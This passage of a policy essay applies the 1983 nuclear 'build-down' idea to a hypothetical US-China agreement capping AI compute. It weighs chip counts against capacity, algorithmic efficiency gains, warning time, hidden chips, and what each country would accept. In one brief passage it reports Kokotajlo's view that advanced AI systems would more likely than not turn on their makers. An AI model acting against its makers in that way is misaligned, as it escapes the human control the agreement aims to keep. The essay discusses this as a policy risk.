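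Reagan's suggestion of a floor works better. If the build-down did not apply to a country with 20 units or fewer, the follower could replace old chips one for one and stay at 20 while the leader fell to 90. The rule would then lead to an equal ceiling, but very slowly, because the leader would have to install 80 new units to bring its total down by 80. Replacing its whole stock once would leave it with 50 units, and doing so again would leave it with 25, still above the ceiling. The leader could also stop the process by installing nothing. A minimum cut of 5 units a year would prevent that, but the leader would still take 16 years to reach 20.

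The five-to-one ratio is only an illustration. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* assumed in a scenario that China had 15 percent of the world's compute, so the ratio would be five to one if the United States had 75 percent. In the same scenario, China concentrated 10 percent of the world's compute in one national project, while the leading American project had 15 to 20 percent, a ratio of at most two to one. Negotiators would have to choose whether to base the starting ratio on each country's total compute or on its largest project.

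Spending figures also suggest a large American lead. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year, while Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion over three years. These figures do not measure the lead, because some of the money buys land, buildings and power, and Alibaba is only one of China's large AI companies.

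The stock of AI chips is also growing quickly, whereas the arsenals of 1983 were fairly stable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that compute doubles every six months. At that rate, only one part in 256 of a country's capacity would be more than four years old. According to the Institute for Progress, chips have stayed in use for training the most advanced models for roughly four years. A country whose stock is growing this fast therefore could not meet a reduction mainly by scrapping what it was about to retire anyway, as the United States could have done in 1982. A build-down would immediately stop the stock from growing and make the country retire chips with years of useful life left.

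### Counting chips instead of capacity

The build-down's sponsors had to choose between counting missiles and counting warheads. A compute agreement would face a similar choice, because newer chips do more work. If a new chip does *k* times the work of an old one and replaces *r* of them, the capacity involved in the exchange changes by a factor of

k/r.

Suppose that each new chip does three times the work of an old one. A country that replaces 100 old chips at two for one ends up with 50 chips that have the capacity of 150 old ones. After three such generations, it would have an eighth as many chips but about 3.4 times its original capacity. To reduce capacity, the number of old chips retired for each new one (*r*) must be greater than the number of old chips whose work a new one can do (*k*), so the two governments would have to agree on a new ratio for each generation of chips.

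The value of *k* can also differ between the two countries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites a finding by DeepSeek researchers that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100. A Chinese company that retired two H100s for each new 910C would keep 30 percent of their capacity. If the follower's 20 units were all H100s and it replaced them this way, it would be left with 6. The leader, with access to chips three times as powerful, would have 150, and the ratio would rise from 5 to 25. American export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy, so a rule that counted chips could let Washington strongly influence how much capacity China lost.

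Measuring capacity avoids most of this. Scher and colleagues use H100-equivalents, which compare chips by how many operations they perform per second. They acknowledge that memory also affects training but consider it less important. Negotiators could still disagree about that choice. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Nvidia's H200 has 20 percent more memory bandwidth than the newer B30A. Negotiators could adapt Kent's method for missiles and count each chip by its operations or its memory bandwidth, whichever rated it higher, though this would make the rule more complicated.

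Older chips are also far from obsolete. The Institute for Progress reports that in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. Hoppers then provided just over half as much installed compute as the newer Blackwells, so retiring all of them would have removed more than a third of the two generations' combined compute.

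### How better algorithms erode a cap

A limit on capacity also weakens over time, because researchers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would match an earlier run of 3 × 10²⁴ after one year, about the amount used for DeepSeek-V3, and one of 9 × 10²⁴ after two.

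If algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year, a country's effective compute stays constant only if its actual compute falls by

1 − 1/g

every year. A threefold gain therefore requires a cut of two-thirds. The estimate is uncertain, so the table also shows a slower and a faster rate.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly cut needed | Left of 100 units after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 50% | 12.5 |
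| Threefold | 67% | 3.7 |
| Fivefold | 80% | 0.8 |

Even the slowest of these rates would outweigh the cuts required by the 1983 rules. If the leader cut its compute by 5 percent while algorithms became three times as efficient, its effective compute would rise from 100 to 285. Under the two-for-one rule and the building plans above, the leader's effective compute would rise to 270 and the follower's from 20 to 36. A follower frozen at 20 units would take about 18 months to match what the leader can do today with 100, if it had the same algorithms.

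The threefold figure is an average over past language models, and progress has sometimes come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Progress could speed up if AI systems automate research, or slow down if there is a shortage of the chips researchers need to test their ideas.

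Gan's model, which assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress, gives a rough estimate of the slowdown. If algorithmic research responded the same way, cutting compute by three-quarters would halve the pace of algorithmic progress, reducing the yearly gain from threefold to about 1.7-fold. A cut of about 42 percent would then be enough to offset that gain in the following year. This is speculative, since the model describes AI capability as a whole and its numbers are illustrative, but it suggests that the cuts in the table may be too large.

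Scher and colleagues conclude that governments must restrict research as well as compute. Their draft lets the head of its technical body change the training threshold immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the coalition's Executive Council approves it, and the United States and China could each veto that approval. Any lasting reduction would therefore need both governments' consent. An automatic yearly cut would supply the "forcing function" that Kent found missing from the first build-down, because the threshold would fall unless both governments agreed to stop it.

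But cuts of two-thirds a year would soon become impossible to enforce. They would lower the limit for unmonitored clusters from 16 H100s to less than one in three years. Inspectors would then have to monitor individual chips, and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if it were possible.

### How much warning each rule leaves

An agreement on AI would be safer if each country had time to respond when the other broke it. Gan models a leader that pauses while a follower six months behind continues. At first, about 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. These ideas contribute less as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up.

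If both countries agree to pause but their compute keeps growing, the catch-up time shrinks. After two years, a follower that secretly resumed development would need only 5.7 months to catch up. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes cooperation unworkable from the start. The results depend on assumed payoffs and on a scenario from the AI Futures Project, so the direction of the effect is more credible than the dates.

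The model gives a good reason to limit installed chips as well as training runs. A freeze on capability that lets compute grow becomes less stable every month. A freeze on chips would stop that growth, and a reduction would slow any secret programme that used the remaining chips. Kokotajlo has the same concern. He expects that if an agreement collapsed, the two countries could resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute, so he wants them to destroy the data centres built in the meantime.

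The effect of an equal ceiling depends on its level. Gan calculates that a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and that deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. In the earlier example, a ceiling of 100 would create this danger because the follower could build up from 20. A ceiling of 20 would not speed up the follower, but it would leave the leader with less compute to respond. The lower ceiling therefore preserves more warning time, but the leader would have to give up 80 percent of its chips.

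Hidden chips, like hidden missiles, also matter more when the permitted totals are low. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. If the leader had 100 units and hid the remaining 1.5, the hidden chips would equal 7.5 percent of a ceiling of 20. After three yearly cuts of two-thirds, the leader could keep about 3.7 units, and the hidden chips would equal about 40 percent of that. The project calculates that a secret programme with 1.5 units would need more than a decade to become decisive, but better algorithms could shorten this considerably.

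### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A country that dismantles a warhead can no longer explode it, but a country that destroys a chip keeps every model it trained on that chip and everything its researchers learned. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded their limit of 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Developers had released many of these models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them, and no agreement could recall those copies. The MIRI draft instead bans large-scale further training of existing models, with a limit of 10²³ operations.

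A ceiling on new training would therefore freeze the stock of existing models. A country that had trained its most powerful models before the agreement could keep using them, while a country that had not would be barred from catching up the same way. This revives a form of the lock-in charge, even though both countries would face the same ceiling. The advantage would fade if the other country could copy the leader's models or obtain open ones of similar quality.

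Retired chips could also return to use, as Arkin had feared the components of old warheads would. Under the MIRI draft, broken and surplus chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, and owners could not salvage or resell the parts without permission.

Because chips, unlike warheads, have civilian uses, governments can restrict how companies use them without reducing their number. In Gan's full-speed scenario, a developer uses 50 percent of its compute for capabilities research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Under the two-for-one rule, the leader could take its reduction of 10 units entirely from customers and keep all its research compute. Kokotajlo has suggested a domestic rule on use instead, such as requiring companies to use 80 percent of their compute for customers and 20 percent for research and development. That would cut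 the leader's research compute from 55 units to 20 and the follower's from 11 to 4.

A limit on use is cheaper than destroying chips and reduces research more, but it gives much less warning because a company could reverse it quickly by reassigning its chips. Scher and colleagues think that if governments decommissioned both the existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They did not propose this because they wanted to preserve the safe uses of existing models. A build-down would lose some of those uses and give much less warning than full decommissioning, since the factories would still be running.

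Nuclear planners also had some idea of how many weapons they needed for retaliation, so the United States could be behind in warheads and still deter an attack. There is no accepted figure for how much compute would protect a country from a rival with more, and nobody knows how much is too much. Scher and colleagues write that the scale of training at which AI becomes especially dangerous is unknown, and they present their own thresholds as guesses. Without either figure, negotiators would have trouble defending any particular floor or ceiling, and the weaker side would have little reason to feel safe at a lower total.

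Restraint is easier with AI than with nuclear weapons in one respect. Kokotajlo points out that advanced AI would be much more dangerous to the country that owns it, because a government can control its missiles far more reliably. He thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on their makers. If he is even partly right, the leader gains some safety by slowing down, whatever its rival does. He also argues that Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress that slowing the United States would slow China too. The Soviet Union, by contrast, kept deploying new ICBMs while the United States deployed none.

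But the leader could not wait for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up during an American pause. In Gan's model, catching up takes 12 months, and the follower can eventually overtake a leader that stays paused.

### Who would accept which rule

Like the Soviet Union in 1964, China would have reason to reject a freeze because it is behind. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". When the two governments discussed AI risks in 2024, the Chinese delegation soon turned the conversation to export controls. Halving both countries' stocks would appeal to Beijing no more than a freeze, because the ratio would stay at five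 to one.

A two-for-one rule would be even worse for the follower, and China could object that it would take a larger share of China's smaller stock. A floor that exempted the follower would resolve this objection, but the United States would then make nearly all the reductions.

An equal ceiling would suit China best. Astral Codex Ten explains that Plan A expects Beijing to agree partly because China is losing the race and would benefit from "an enforced tie". Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their draft. Washington would probably accept that loss only if it feared its own AI systems more than Chinese competition. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A assumes such a political change. He notes that its authors individually give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and that their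 analysis gives the agreement about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

The rules for changing a ceiling would also affect who accepted it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for explaining in detail how governments would make compute visible but giving no procedures for deciding what to do next. If both governments had to agree before the ceiling could rise, either could hold the other back indefinitely. A schedule fixed in advance would avoid this, but it could be badly wrong if algorithms improved faster than expected.

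Any of these rules would also have to deal with export controls. An equal ceiling would mean little to China if China could not buy or make enough chips to reach it. Karpov made a similar complaint about the Soviet allowance of ICBM warheads. Lifting the controls would let China use its full allowance, but the United States would lose one of its main advantages before knowing whether the agreement would last.

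American companies and officials argue that chips are only part of the competition. Anthropic, an AI developer with a commercial interest in the question, credits the controls with holding China back but says Chinese laboratories have stayed close through talent, loopholes and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The Trump administration has made the same accusation about distillation and threatened sanctions, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). If distillation matters as much as they claim, the United States would probably want limits on it in return for accepting equal compute. China would then have to submit to inspections and also give up a cheap way of catching up.

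The official US-China talks have a much smaller aim than limiting compute. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) describes a formal dialogue and an emergency channel for AI incidents. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. The two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. Such a channel is easier to accept than any limit on compute because neither country has to give up chips or let the other inspect its data centres.
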